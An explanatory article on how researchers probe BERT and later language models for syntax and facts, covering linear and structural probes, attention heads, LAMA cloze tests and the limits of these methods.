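# Do language models represent the world and know facts? The evidence from probing BERT and its successors

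## Hidden states, probes and fill-in-the-blank questions

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. It computes them from a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the predictions are good. In 2018 a team at Google released a language model called BERT. Their paper, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), reported better results than any earlier system on eleven language tasks, including answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nobody had programmed grammar or geography into the model. Whatever it had learned was stored in its 110 million parameters (340 million in the larger version), and no one could read it directly from them.

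Some researchers began to test BERT by looking for grammar in its internal states. Others gave it sentences with a word missing to see whether it could supply facts such as a poet's birthplace. Researchers have since applied both methods to much larger models, but it is still debatable whether such systems represent anything about the world, or know anything, beyond the patterns of the text they learned from. BERT-style models are still widely used. *TabiBERT* (2025), which presents a Turkish one, notes that text-generating models now dominate research, while BERT-style models still do much of the everyday classifying, tagging and searching.

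### Tokens, layers and hidden states

BERT first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. "Flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". Each token gets a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT), and the model adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per token. A hidden state is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer.

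These layers follow a design called the transformer, whose central operation is attention. In simplified form, attention computes for each token a weighted sum of the vectors in the sentence:

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ

The weights αᵢⱼ add up to one and are larger where the vectors of tokens i and j match well. A real transformer multiplies the vectors by learned matrices before matching and summing them, runs several such sums side by side, adds the result to the token's existing vector and then applies a small further network. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate why this is useful with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" refers to the chicken, but it would refer to the road if the last word were "wide", so a useful vector for "it" has to draw on other words in the sentence.

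Older methods gave each word a single static vector, which is the same in every sentence. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, produced such vectors by training simple models to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. In the standard example, from Devlin's lecture slides on BERT, "bank" has one static vector, whereas BERT computes one vector for it in "open a bank account" and another in "on the river bank".

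Static vectors still hold a surprising amount of information. If you subtract the vector for France from the vector for Paris and add the one for Germany, the nearest word should be Berlin. On a large set of analogies about meaning, including capitals, currencies and family terms, the better of the two methods got 55 per cent exactly right. Any study that finds a link between capitals and countries inside BERT has to take this into account, because a model with no grasp of sentences can capture much of that link.

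### Learning by filling gaps

BERT's training procedure picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The procedure replaces 80 per cent of the chosen tokens with a special token, [MASK], and 10 per cent with a random word, so that "my dog is hairy" may become "my dog is apple". It leaves the remaining 10 per cent unchanged. Devlin and colleagues mixed the three because [MASK] never appears when people later use the model. As a useful side effect, BERT cannot tell which words are genuine, so it must compute an informative vector for every token.

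The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that BERT assigned to the original word. Google's team trained BERT for a million steps, about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The Wikipedia text matters for any test of facts because it may contain the exact sentence that states the answer.

GPT-style models, which OpenAI introduced in 2018, learn to predict the next word. When such a model computes a token's vector, attention can draw only on that token and the ones before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a special case of masking, in which the mask covers everything to the right. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared matched pairs of BERT-style and GPT-style models, trained on the same data with the same recipe. The BERT-style models did better at classification and retrieval, and the GPT-style models did better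 at generating text. Researchers can test BERT with a gap anywhere in a sentence, but a GPT-style model needs the gap at the end. Its hidden state for "Dante" in "Dante was born in Florence" also contains no information from the word "Florence".

### One sentence from input to ranking

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) opens its study of BERT's factual recall with the sentence "Dante was born in [MASK]." If BERT's vocabulary contains each of these words whole, the model receives eight tokens: an opening marker, the four words, [MASK], the full stop and a closing separator. It looks up a vector for each token. At this stage the vector at [MASK] contains no information about Dante or births, and would be identical in "The cat sat on [MASK]."

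The first layer's attention then mixes in material from the other tokens. Later layers do the same with vectors that have already absorbed some context. After the twelfth layer, the hidden state h at [MASK] depends on the whole sentence. BERT compares h with a stored row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, which yields a score uᵢ for each, and an operation called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

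pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Sorting the vocabulary by these probabilities ranks the possible answers. In Petroni and colleagues' illustration, "Florence" ranks first.

Their results also include a full ranking for a less famous Florentine, the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. The larger BERT ranked Rome first, followed by Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, all Italian cities. The log probabilities were −1.8 for both Rome and Florence and −1.9 for Naples, or roughly 17, 17 and 15 per cent. The usual measure, P@1, is the share of queries for which the correct answer ranks first, so this query counts as a failure even though Florence, the correct answer, was nearly tied with Rome.

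### Two ways of testing

A cloze query is a fill-in-the-blank sentence given directly to the model, like the one about Dante. Petroni and colleagues assembled a large set of them, called LAMA. The tester doesn't train anything, so a correct answer must come from the model or from luck.

A probe works differently. It is a small separate model that somebody trains to predict a property from hidden states, while the language model itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term for networks that classify images, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Their linear form is still the common one:

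softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is a hidden state, A is a matrix with one row for each possible label, and b holds one offset per label. If the labels are "noun" and "verb" and h has 768 numbers, the probe has 1,538 adjustable numbers. It divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary, with nouns on one side and verbs on the other.

A linear probe is small compared with BERT, but it can still give misleading results. Because each hidden state has 768 numbers, the probe can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, including a random one. Researchers therefore train the probe on one part of the data and score it on a held-out part. If the same word appears in both parts, the probe may simply have memorised its label, a worry that later led to control tasks with random labels.

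For labels, the usual score is accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe gets right. It means little without a baseline: where nine words in ten are nouns, the constant answer "noun" scores 90 per cent. For quantities such as a latitude or a year, the probe drops the softmax and outputs a number, and the usual score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

In this formula, y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. If a probe predicts 1220, 1300 and 1380 for three people born in 1200, 1300 and 1400, the squared errors add up to 800 and the squared distances of the true values from their average add up to 20,000, so R² is 0.96. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe did no better than guessing the average every time. R² can be negative on held-out data.

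A probe measures how much information that particular kind of probe can decode from a layer, which may be less than the layer contains. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can lose information about the input but never gain any. Yet when Alain and Bengio placed linear probes along an image classifier called ResNet-50, the error in naming the pictured object fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent near the end. The raw pixels already contained the answer, but in a form that no linear probe could decode.

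### Decodable, used, known

Suppose a probe predicts people's birthplaces from a model's hidden states. Discussions of such results often conflate three claims. The first is that the information is decodable, which the probe's success shows. The second is that the model uses the information, meaning that removing or changing it alters the model's output in the way its content predicts. The third is that the model represents or knows the fact. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the gap between the first two claims to the method, because researchers train the probe separately from the language model and the probe's score does not take the language model's original task into account.

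An invented model illustrates the gaps. It completes "X was born in [MASK]" with either Florence or London, and its hidden state has only two numbers. The first is +1 if X's surname ends in a vowel and −1 otherwise. The second is +1 if the surname has more than five letters and −1 otherwise. The score for Florence equals the first number, the score for London is its negative, and the second number affects neither score.

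A probe can decode the length of the name from the second number without error. But flipping that number changes none of the answers, so the model doesn't use name length to produce them.

The model's first number encodes whether a name ends in a vowel, but on a small test it can look as if it encodes birthplace. The model answers correctly for Dante, Machiavelli and Botticelli, all born in Florence, and for Milton, Keats and Turner, all born in London. A probe for birthplace is also perfect, and flipping the first number switches the answer from one city to the other, as one would expect if that number stood for birthplace. But Ada Lovelace was born in London, and because her name ends in a vowel, the model answers "Florence" with a probability of 88 per cent. Under the working definition of Petroni and colleagues, a model knows a fact if it fills the blank correctly, so this model knows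 where Dante was born. Most people mean more than that by "know", though philosophers disagree about what more is required.

Both gaps appear in real models as well as toy ones. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), citing earlier work in *A Primer in BERTology*, report that BERT tends to label people with Italian-sounding names as Italian, including people who are not. On the other gap, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a property, such as verb tense, with models whose task did not. Probes scored about the same on both. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3 14B. Probes recovered which broader category a concept belongs to, often with reasonable accuracy, but the directions they found had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

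Conversely, information can be present in the hidden state but missing from the answer. When a model chooses between two answers, only the difference between their two stored rows matters, so the choice depends on the hidden state along one fixed direction, whereas a probe can use a different direction. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) documents this in Pythia-6.9B, a GPT-style model. Partway through training, its hidden states already separated singular from plural subjects, but its output did not yet reflect the difference. The scores can also contain information that the top answer doesn't. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model always ranks the same answer first, although the correct answer can be determined exactly from the runner-up's score.

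For people who rely on a model's statements, the Lovelace case is the most worrying. They cannot foresee such errors from a record of correct answers, and the errors affect whoever does not fit the pattern. Examining the model's hidden states could help. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) takes the accuracy of a linear readout of those states and subtracts the accuracy of the model's own yes-or-no answers about cause and effect. A large positive gap means that the hidden states match the evidence much more often than the stated answers do.

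But a check on a model's hidden states has the same weaknesses as any other probe. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes on Gemma-3-4b-it, a chat model, to recognise harmful requests. One probe scored 99.6 per cent on data like its training data, but it caught only 29.5 and 34.2 per cent of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections, so the researchers doubted that it had ever detected harmfulness.

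## What probes found inside BERT, 2018 to 2020

BERT's release prompted so many studies of its inner workings that the work became known as BERTology. Rogers and colleagues covered more than 150 studies in their 2020 survey, and more of these dealt with grammar than with meaning. Linguists had already labelled large collections of sentences by hand, which gave researchers the labels they needed to train probes.

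### Probing for grammar and roles

Before BERT, language software often worked as a pipeline of separate programs. One labelled the words as nouns, verbs and so on, another worked out how the words fitted together, and later ones determined who did what to whom, or which expressions referred to the same person. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) turned these jobs into eight probing tasks, a design they called edge probing.

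For the sentence "Mary pushed John", the probe in the semantic role task receives the hidden states of "pushed" and "Mary" and has to predict that Mary is the one pushing. It receives nothing from the other words, so any information about the rest of the sentence must reach it through those hidden states. The baseline was the same kind of probe trained on the context-free token vectors that BERT looks up before its first layer.

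The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's predicted labels that are correct) with recall R (the share of the correct labels that it predicts):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The larger BERT got these scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row is an extra set of difficult pronouns.

| Task | Example of a correct prediction | Without context | With BERT's layers |
|---|---|---|---|
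| Parts of speech | "brand" is a noun | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Phrases | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | "atmosphere" is the subject in "Atmosphere is always fun" | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | "Disney" is an organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | Mary is the one who pushes | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | "Disney" and "it" are the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 |
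| Properties of roles | the pusher is aware of pushing | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | the pressure caused the burst | 56.2 | 82.4 |
| Difficult pronouns | in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", "they" are the characters | 53.0 | 61.4 |

The gap between the two columns is more informative than the high scores in the right column. A probe can label most parts of speech from the word alone, since a word like "brand" is usually a noun. Context improved the scores for phrases and dependencies much more than for parts of speech. It added little for the properties of roles, and the gain on difficult pronouns is uncertain, with a margin of error of about six points.

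Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps mainly with syntax and much less with meaning. BERT's results fit this only loosely, since coreference gained as much as syntactic dependencies did. Relations gained the most, but many of those examples can be solved by spotting a word such as "caused". With ELMo, an earlier model from 2018, the team found that adding an unordered list of the sentence's words to the baseline produced more than 70 per cent of the gain on relations.

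They used ELMo for two further checks. First, they replaced its learned weights above the word level with random ones. The probes still beat the baseline, but learning accounted for over 70 per cent of the total gain. Second, they gave the baseline probe two neighbouring words on each side. This closed 79 per cent of the gap to ELMo, so much of the useful context was very local. ELMo also carried some information over longer distances, since its score on dependencies fell by only seven points when eight tokens separated the two words.

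### Does BERT work in stages?

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used the same tasks to ask where in the network each kind of information appears. They trained a series of probes for each task. The first received only the initial token vectors, the next also received layer 1, the next layers 1 and 2, and so on. If Δₗ is the improvement in score from adding layer l, the "expected layer" for a task is

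Σₗ l·Δₗ / Σₗ Δₗ

If adding layer 1 raises the score by six points, adding layer 4 raises it by two, and the other layers add nothing, the expected layer is (1 × 6 + 4 × 2) / 8 = 1.75. As a second measure, the researchers gave one probe all the layers at once and let it learn how much weight to put on each.

On both measures, the tasks followed roughly the order of the old pipeline, with parts of speech first, then phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The smaller BERT, with 12 layers instead of 24, showed the same general order.

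Individual sentences often departed from the pipeline order. In a baseball report saying that a player "smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled Toronto as a place. Once the probes had identified Toronto as what was "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, meaning the team. Information about roles seems to have corrected a simpler decision, which a strict pipeline would not allow because it passes information only forwards.

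The average order also doesn't account for the distance between words. Part-of-speech labels concern a single word, but coreference can link words that are far apart. Probes may need higher layers for coreference only because distant words take longer to combine. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original finding and then sorted the test examples by the distance they spanned. Within each range of distances, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But long dependencies (nine tokens or more) had a higher expected layer than short named entities (three to five).

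Varying the mix of distances could produce only 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks, so the layers aren't interchangeable. But a ranking from a single dataset partly reflects how long its examples are, and it is weak evidence that BERT carries out the steps of a pipeline. Other studies in Rogers and colleagues' survey also disagree about the early stages. One found that parts of speech were easiest to decode from the middle layers. The studies agreed more widely that information about syntax is most prominent around the middle of the network.

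### A syntax tree in the distances between words

In edge probing, the probe receives the words to look at and predicts only their label. Hewitt and Manning (2019) examined whether BERT's hidden states contain the whole structure of a sentence in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*.

Linguists often draw that structure as a tree that connects each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of connections on the path between them. The companion article *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". It contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. In the tree, "chef" is one connection away from "was", and "store" is four connections away from it.

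Hewitt and Manning tested whether one matrix B could turn hidden states into points whose squared distances match the distances in the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two words, and d(i, j) is their distance in the tree. Consider the sentence "She quietly left". Both "she" and "quietly" depend on "left", so each is one step from it, and they are two steps from each other even though they stand side by side. Suppose the hidden states have only three numbers:

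- she: (1, 0, 0)
- quietly: (0, 1, 0)
- left: (0, 0, 3)

Without B, the squared distance between "she" and "quietly" is 1 + 1 = 2, and each is 1 + 9 = 10 away from "left". The wrong pair is closest. Now let B keep the first two numbers and drop the third, which might encode something unrelated to syntax. As a matrix, B has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and it gives:

- she and left: B(1, 0, −3) = (1, 0), with squared length 1
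- quietly and left: B(0, 1, −3) = (0, 1), with squared length 1
- she and quietly: B(1, −1, 0) = (1, −1), with squared length 2

These equal the distances in the tree. The tree can be recovered by joining the closest pairs until all the words are connected, which links "she" and "quietly" to "left". Squaring is convenient because, if every connection in a tree has length one and is perpendicular to all the others, Pythagoras' theorem makes the squared distance between two words equal to the number of steps between them.

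Hewitt and Manning trained B on newspaper sentences whose trees linguists had already drawn, adjusting it to reduce the average difference between the two sides of the formula. As with any probe, they then tested whether the same B worked on new sentences.

The probe recovered most of the connections, 82.5 per cent from layer 15 of the larger BERT and 79.8 per cent from layer 7 of the smaller one. Joining each word to the next recovered 48.9 per cent. The strongest baseline, a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, reached 59.8 per cent. Letting B output more than 64 or 128 numbers per word brought no further improvement, although the larger BERT's hidden states have 1,024.

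These distances don't show which of two connected words depends on the other. To find that, the researchers trained another matrix so that the squared length of each transformed vector matched the word's depth in the tree. This probe correctly identified the word at the top of the tree about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the random network.

Hewitt and Manning took the results as evidence that BERT's vectors contain entire syntax trees. They slightly overstated it, because at 82.5 per cent accuracy a tree with 20 connections has three or four wrong ones on average. Still, nobody had trained BERT on trees, and a linear map is a strict test. The result establishes that syntax can be decoded from the vectors in this form.

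### What attention heads show

Each layer of BERT computes several attention sums in parallel, each in a unit called an attention head. The smaller BERT has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, 144 in all. Because a head assigns a weight to every pair of tokens, the weights can seem to show which words belong together.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether BERT's attention heads track grammatical relations, without training anything. For each word, they took the other word that a head weighted most heavily as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with simple rules, such as always choosing the next word. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 per cent accuracy, against 40.0 for the best such rule. Another linked words like "the" to their nouns with 94.3 per cent accuracy, against 51.7.

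The results for other relations were less impressive. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4 per cent and the rule scored 70.2. No head did well on syntax as a whole. The best got 34.5 per cent of all connections right, compared with 26.3 for the rule. Another head was fairly good at coreference, picking a correct earlier mention 65 per cent of the time, close to the 69 per cent of a small hand-written program.

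Combining the heads worked much better. A probe that used all the attention weights together with static word vectors attached 77 per cent of words correctly. The same kind of probe attached only 30 per cent correctly when the attention weights came from a BERT with randomly initialised layers.

But most attention has no such interpretation. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to this token when their function doesn't apply. For example, the head for direct objects attended mostly to the separator when the current word wasn't a noun. They also estimated that slightly changing the attention to the separator would barely change BERT's predictions, so a large attention weight can have almost no effect on the output.

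Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, studied versions of BERT that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples of one task. They sorted the heads' attention patterns into five types. Some consisted of attention to neighbouring tokens or to the special tokens at the edges of a passage. Only one type was varied enough that it might reflect further linguistic structure, and it made up 32 to 61 per cent of the patterns, depending on the task. These figures are upper limits on the share that reflects such structure, because a pattern can be varied without reflecting any.

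In the original BERT, 2 of the 144 attention heads stood out across 473 sentences for connecting a word like "agitated" with the person who is agitated. Switching off some heads in the fine-tuned models improved performance by up to 3.2 percentage points.

### Where BERT failed

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, used cloze queries instead of probes. She took them from experiments on human readers in which an early brain response did not reflect information that people use when they have time to think. This makes the tests hard for any system that relies on rough associations between words.

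In one item from a set of 34, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a woman kisses him, so he asks her to stop wearing "that [MASK]". People largely agree on "lipstick". Across the set, the larger BERT ranked the expected word first in 12 items and the smaller one in 8. Both ranked it in the top five about half the time.

Another set reversed people's roles, for example by having a customer serve a waitress instead of a waitress serve a customer. BERT generally gave the verb a higher probability in the sensible version, but the difference was smaller than for people, and BERT was poor at producing the right verb itself.

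BERT failed most clearly on negation. It easily completed "A robin is a [MASK]" with "bird", but when Ettinger added "not", its predictions did not adjust to the change in meaning. Other researchers soon extended this result with negated LAMA queries. People rarely write that a robin is not a tree, so ordinary text gives a model few such sentences to learn from, but a model whose answers barely change when "not" is added is still a poor source of facts.

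BERT was also weak on numbers. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, trained probes to find the largest number in a list, recover a number's value from its vector, and add numbers. Even static word vectors accurately encoded the size of numbers up to 1,000. BERT was less exact than ELMo, which builds its word vectors from characters. Rogers and colleagues attributed this partly to BERT's tokenization, which may split two numbers of similar size into quite different pieces, so that they start out with unrelated vectors.

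BERT also had trouble with names. *What's in a Name?* (2020) tested a fine-tuned BERT on a coreference task with 210 documents, replacing a person's name throughout each document and trying 50 different names. In roughly 85 per cent of the documents, at least one of the 50 names changed which expressions the model grouped together. The survey states that replacing names "changes 85% of predictions", which is easy to misread as the effect of a single replacement.

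The effect was still large. The model's F1 was 60.9 with the least favourable names and 87.9 with the most favourable. In one case, changing "Chris Hill" to "Sam Rusnock" made the model treat Rusnock and a Speaker Gingrich as the same man. How common a name was in the fine-tuning data didn't explain the differences in paraphrase recognition, the only task where the researchers checked this.

Rogers and colleagues suggest that BERT has no general notion of a named person or place. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because new names barely changed the score of a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage. The score fell from 82.0 to 81.9, although the researchers tried only ten names per question in that test.

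The last failure concerns inference. Someone who knows that people drive boats can infer that boats need fuel, since things that people drive usually do. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, collected over 200,000 human judgements about such properties and uses of objects. They concluded that the models of the time learned only associations that somebody had explicitly written down. Rogers and colleagues give the example that BERT could supply the facts that houses are big and that people walk into them, but could not infer that houses are bigger than people, which hardly anyone writes down because readers already know it.

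### The survey's conclusions and cautions

Rogers and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned a surprising amount of syntax, some information about meaning, and many facts, but could not reason with those facts. They suggested that BERT did well on syntax probes but still behaved badly either because its knowledge of syntax is incomplete or because it doesn't need that knowledge for its tasks. They thought the second explanation more likely, partly because extra training on syntax trees had made little difference to performance on other tasks.

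They overstated some of their evidence. They cite Ettinger as showing that shuffling the words of a sentence did not change BERT's predictions. But in her lipstick test, shuffling the first sentence cut the larger model's accuracy from 35.3 to 17.4 per cent, so word order mattered there.

The survey's cautions about method have held up better. A probe can miss a pattern that is present, and even when it finds one, it doesn't show how the model uses it. A complex probe may also learn much of the pattern itself, so some researchers measure its selectivity, meaning how much better it does on real labels than on random ones. Different methods can also give conflicting results. RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, scored lower than BERT with one method of extracting syntax trees and higher with another. The survey therefore recommended studying what a model relies on to make predictions, for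 example with amnesic probing, which removes a piece of information and measures the effect.

### Tests on newer models

All these results describe models from 2018 and 2019, and BERT's failures don't show that language models in general have the same limits. Researchers have since revisited several of these questions with newer systems.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) re-examines the structural probe and a more recent relative of it. Words that are close in a syntax tree also tend to be close in the sentence, so linking each word to the next recovers almost half of the tree's connections. A probe could therefore score well by tracking word order or other statistical cues instead of abstract syntax. The paper checks for this by testing the probes under a range of linguistic conditions, since an average score would hide how results differ between conditions.

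The survey's caution about successful probes applies to much larger models too, as the earlier example of singular and plural subjects in Pythia-6.9B shows.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tests how current text embedding models, including some built on Qwen and Mistral, represent numbers. These models turn a whole sentence or paragraph into a vector, so the researchers could test numbers in context instead of one at a time. They still found a numeracy gap. Many search systems use such vectors to choose which documents a chatbot receives, so if the vectors for "2 per cent" and "20 per cent" are too similar, the chatbot may get the wrong document.

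## Testing BERT as a knowledge base, 2019 to 2020

Ettinger tested BERT on about two hundred sentences. In the same year, Petroni and colleagues gave it about 51,000 cloze queries to find out how many facts it could supply. They wanted to know whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence).

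Extracting a knowledge base from text takes a chain of programs. One finds the names, another works out which person or place each name refers to, and a third detects the relations between them. These programs often need labelled examples, and each one's errors carry over to the next. A language model needs neither this chain nor the labelled examples. Nobody has to decide in advance which relations to store, and a user can ask about any relation that can be expressed in a sentence.

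### How LAMA works

Petroni and colleagues, who counted a fact as known if a model filled the blank correctly, took their facts from four sources:

- Google-RE, a set of facts that people extracted by hand from Wikipedia. LAMA uses birthplaces, birth dates and places of death.
- T-REx, a set of triples from the database Wikidata, which a program matched to Wikipedia sentences. LAMA uses 41 relations, with up to 1,000 facts for each.
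- ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge, such as that ravens can fly.
- SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. LAMA uses 305 that make sense without the passage.

The researchers wrote one template for each relation in the first two sources, such as "[S] was born in [O]", and filled in the subjects. For ConceptNet, they masked a word in an existing sentence. They rewrote the SQuAD questions by hand, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by [MASK]".

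Every answer is a single token, which rules out answers like "New York". Longer answers would need a procedure for assembling them, and its settings would affect the score. The models' vocabularies also differed greatly in size, with about 30,000 tokens for BERT and 800,000 for ELMo. Ranking the correct answer first is harder when there are more candidates, so every model ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens they all shared.

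Petroni and colleagues computed the main score, P@1, for each relation and then averaged over relations, so a relation with 200 queries counts as much as one with 1,000. When a query had several correct answers, such as the neighbors of a country, they removed the correct answers listed in the data, except the one being tested, before ranking.

They compared the language models with three alternatives. The simplest always gives the most common answer for each relation in the test data, which gives it an advantage. The second is a relation extractor, a program that reads sentences and outputs triples. They gave it the sentences that state the facts. The third, DrQA, searches Wikipedia for relevant articles and picks an answer from them.

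The relation extractor also used an "oracle" that matched names to the right entities, even when the extractor had found the wrong ones. If a sentence said that Dante was born in Florence and the extractor extracted that Virgil was born in Rome, the oracle would link Virgil to Dante and Rome to Florence, and the answer would count as correct because the relation was of the right type. With simple name matching instead, the extractor scored only 6.1 per cent on T-REx.

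### What BERT scored

These are the P@1 scores in per cent. In a one-to-one relation, such as that between countries and capitals, each subject has one object and each object has one subject. Birthplace is many-to-one, because many people are born in the same city, and sharing a border is many-to-many.

| Facts | Queries | Commonest answer | Relation extraction with oracle | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
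|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, all | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Birthplace | 2,937 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 16.1 |
| Place of death | 765 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| Birth date | 1,825 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| One-to-one | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
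| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | – | 14.1 | 17.4 |

The larger BERT almost matched the relation extractor on T-REx and beat it on Google-RE, although nobody had trained BERT to answer questions. The other language models in the study scored between 4.7 and 18.3 per cent on T-REx, lower than always guessing the most common answer would have scored. Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models might become a viable alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text.

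The comparison is between BERT and automatically built databases. BERT's 32.3 per cent on T-REx is impressive for a model not trained to answer questions, but very poor for a reference work, since Wikidata would score 100 per cent as the source of the answers.

The average also combines very different results. BERT scores 74.5 per cent on one-to-one relations, but these are only two of the 41 relations, "capital" and "capital of". Always guessing the most common answer is almost useless for these two, so BERT must have some information about the particular country or city. On many-to-many relations, BERT does only 2.3 points better than this kind of guessing, and on birth dates it does slightly worse.

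On SQuAD, DrQA scored 37.5 per cent, more than twice the score of the larger BERT. The gap was much smaller when the researchers counted a correct answer anywhere in the top ten, with 57.1 per cent for BERT and 63.5 for DrQA. On T-REx, BERT ranked the correct answer in the top ten about 60 per cent of the time. These top-ten results are weaker evidence of knowledge than they may seem, because BERT usually gives answers of the right type even when they are wrong. For example, a list of ten major languages will often include a person's native language.

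### Is the score a lower bound?

Petroni and colleagues argued that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows, because a model that fails with their wording of a question might answer correctly with another. They compared this to a database that stores a relation under one name and returns nothing when a user searches for it under another.

Some of BERT's errors fit this argument well. The larger BERT completed "English bulldog is a subclass of [MASK]" with "dogs" instead of "dog". It placed the Australian politician Gordon Scholes in the "Labour" party, but the party spells its name "Labor". The smaller BERT got none of 966 nationality queries right, according to the per-relation results in Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*. The template, which Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) reproduce in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, was "[X] is [MASK] citizen".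 An English speaker would put "French" in that gap, but the expected answer is "France". The score of zero is probably due more to the template than to BERT. Researchers soon began to search for better wordings automatically.

Bad wording can make a score too low, but lucky guesses make it too high. If there are enough lucky guesses, the score is no longer a lower bound on the facts that a model has stored, though it remains a lower bound on the queries that the model can answer.

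Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might not be getting its answers "for the right reasons". It could have learned which objects tend to occur with which subjects without understanding the sentences that connect them. One of their results also suggests this. BERT did better when the correct answer occurred often in its training text, but not when the subject did. If the scores mostly reflected stored facts about individual subjects, one would expect BERT to do better on frequently mentioned subjects.

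### Guessing from names

Poerner and colleagues compared BERT to a friend at a quiz who guesses people's native languages from their names alone. The friend correctly answers French for the actor Jean Marais, but says "Italian, I guess" for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor. The smaller BERT gave the same two answers. It also answered Albanian for Orane Demazis and Kurdish for Kad Merad, who are French actors too.

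To measure how much such guessing contributed, the researchers used two filters to remove queries from Google-RE and T-REx. The first deletes a query if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by [MASK]" or "Christmas Island is named after [MASK]". It removed 81 per cent of the queries about manufacturers and 75 per cent of those about what something is named after.

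The second filter is for people's names. For a query about Jean Marais's native language, the researchers gave BERT two further queries:

- "Jean is a common name in the following language: [MASK]."
- "Marais is a common name in the following language: [MASK]."

If "French" was among the top three answers to either one, they deleted the original query. They did the same for nationality, birthplace, place of death and languages used, asking about a country or city where appropriate. They called the remaining queries LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

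Averaged over all 44 relations, the smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2 to 22.3 per cent after the first filter and to 20.2 after the second. The larger BERT's fell from 30.6 to 24.6 and then to 23.0. Most of the loss therefore came from queries that contained their own answer. The smaller BERT's scores on individual relations changed by very different amounts:

| Relation | All queries | After both filters |
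|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 85.6 | 31.4 |
| Named after | 61.6 | 5.0 |
| Native language | 72.2 | 45.8 |
| Birthplace (Google-RE) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| Capital of | 73.9 | 74.8 |

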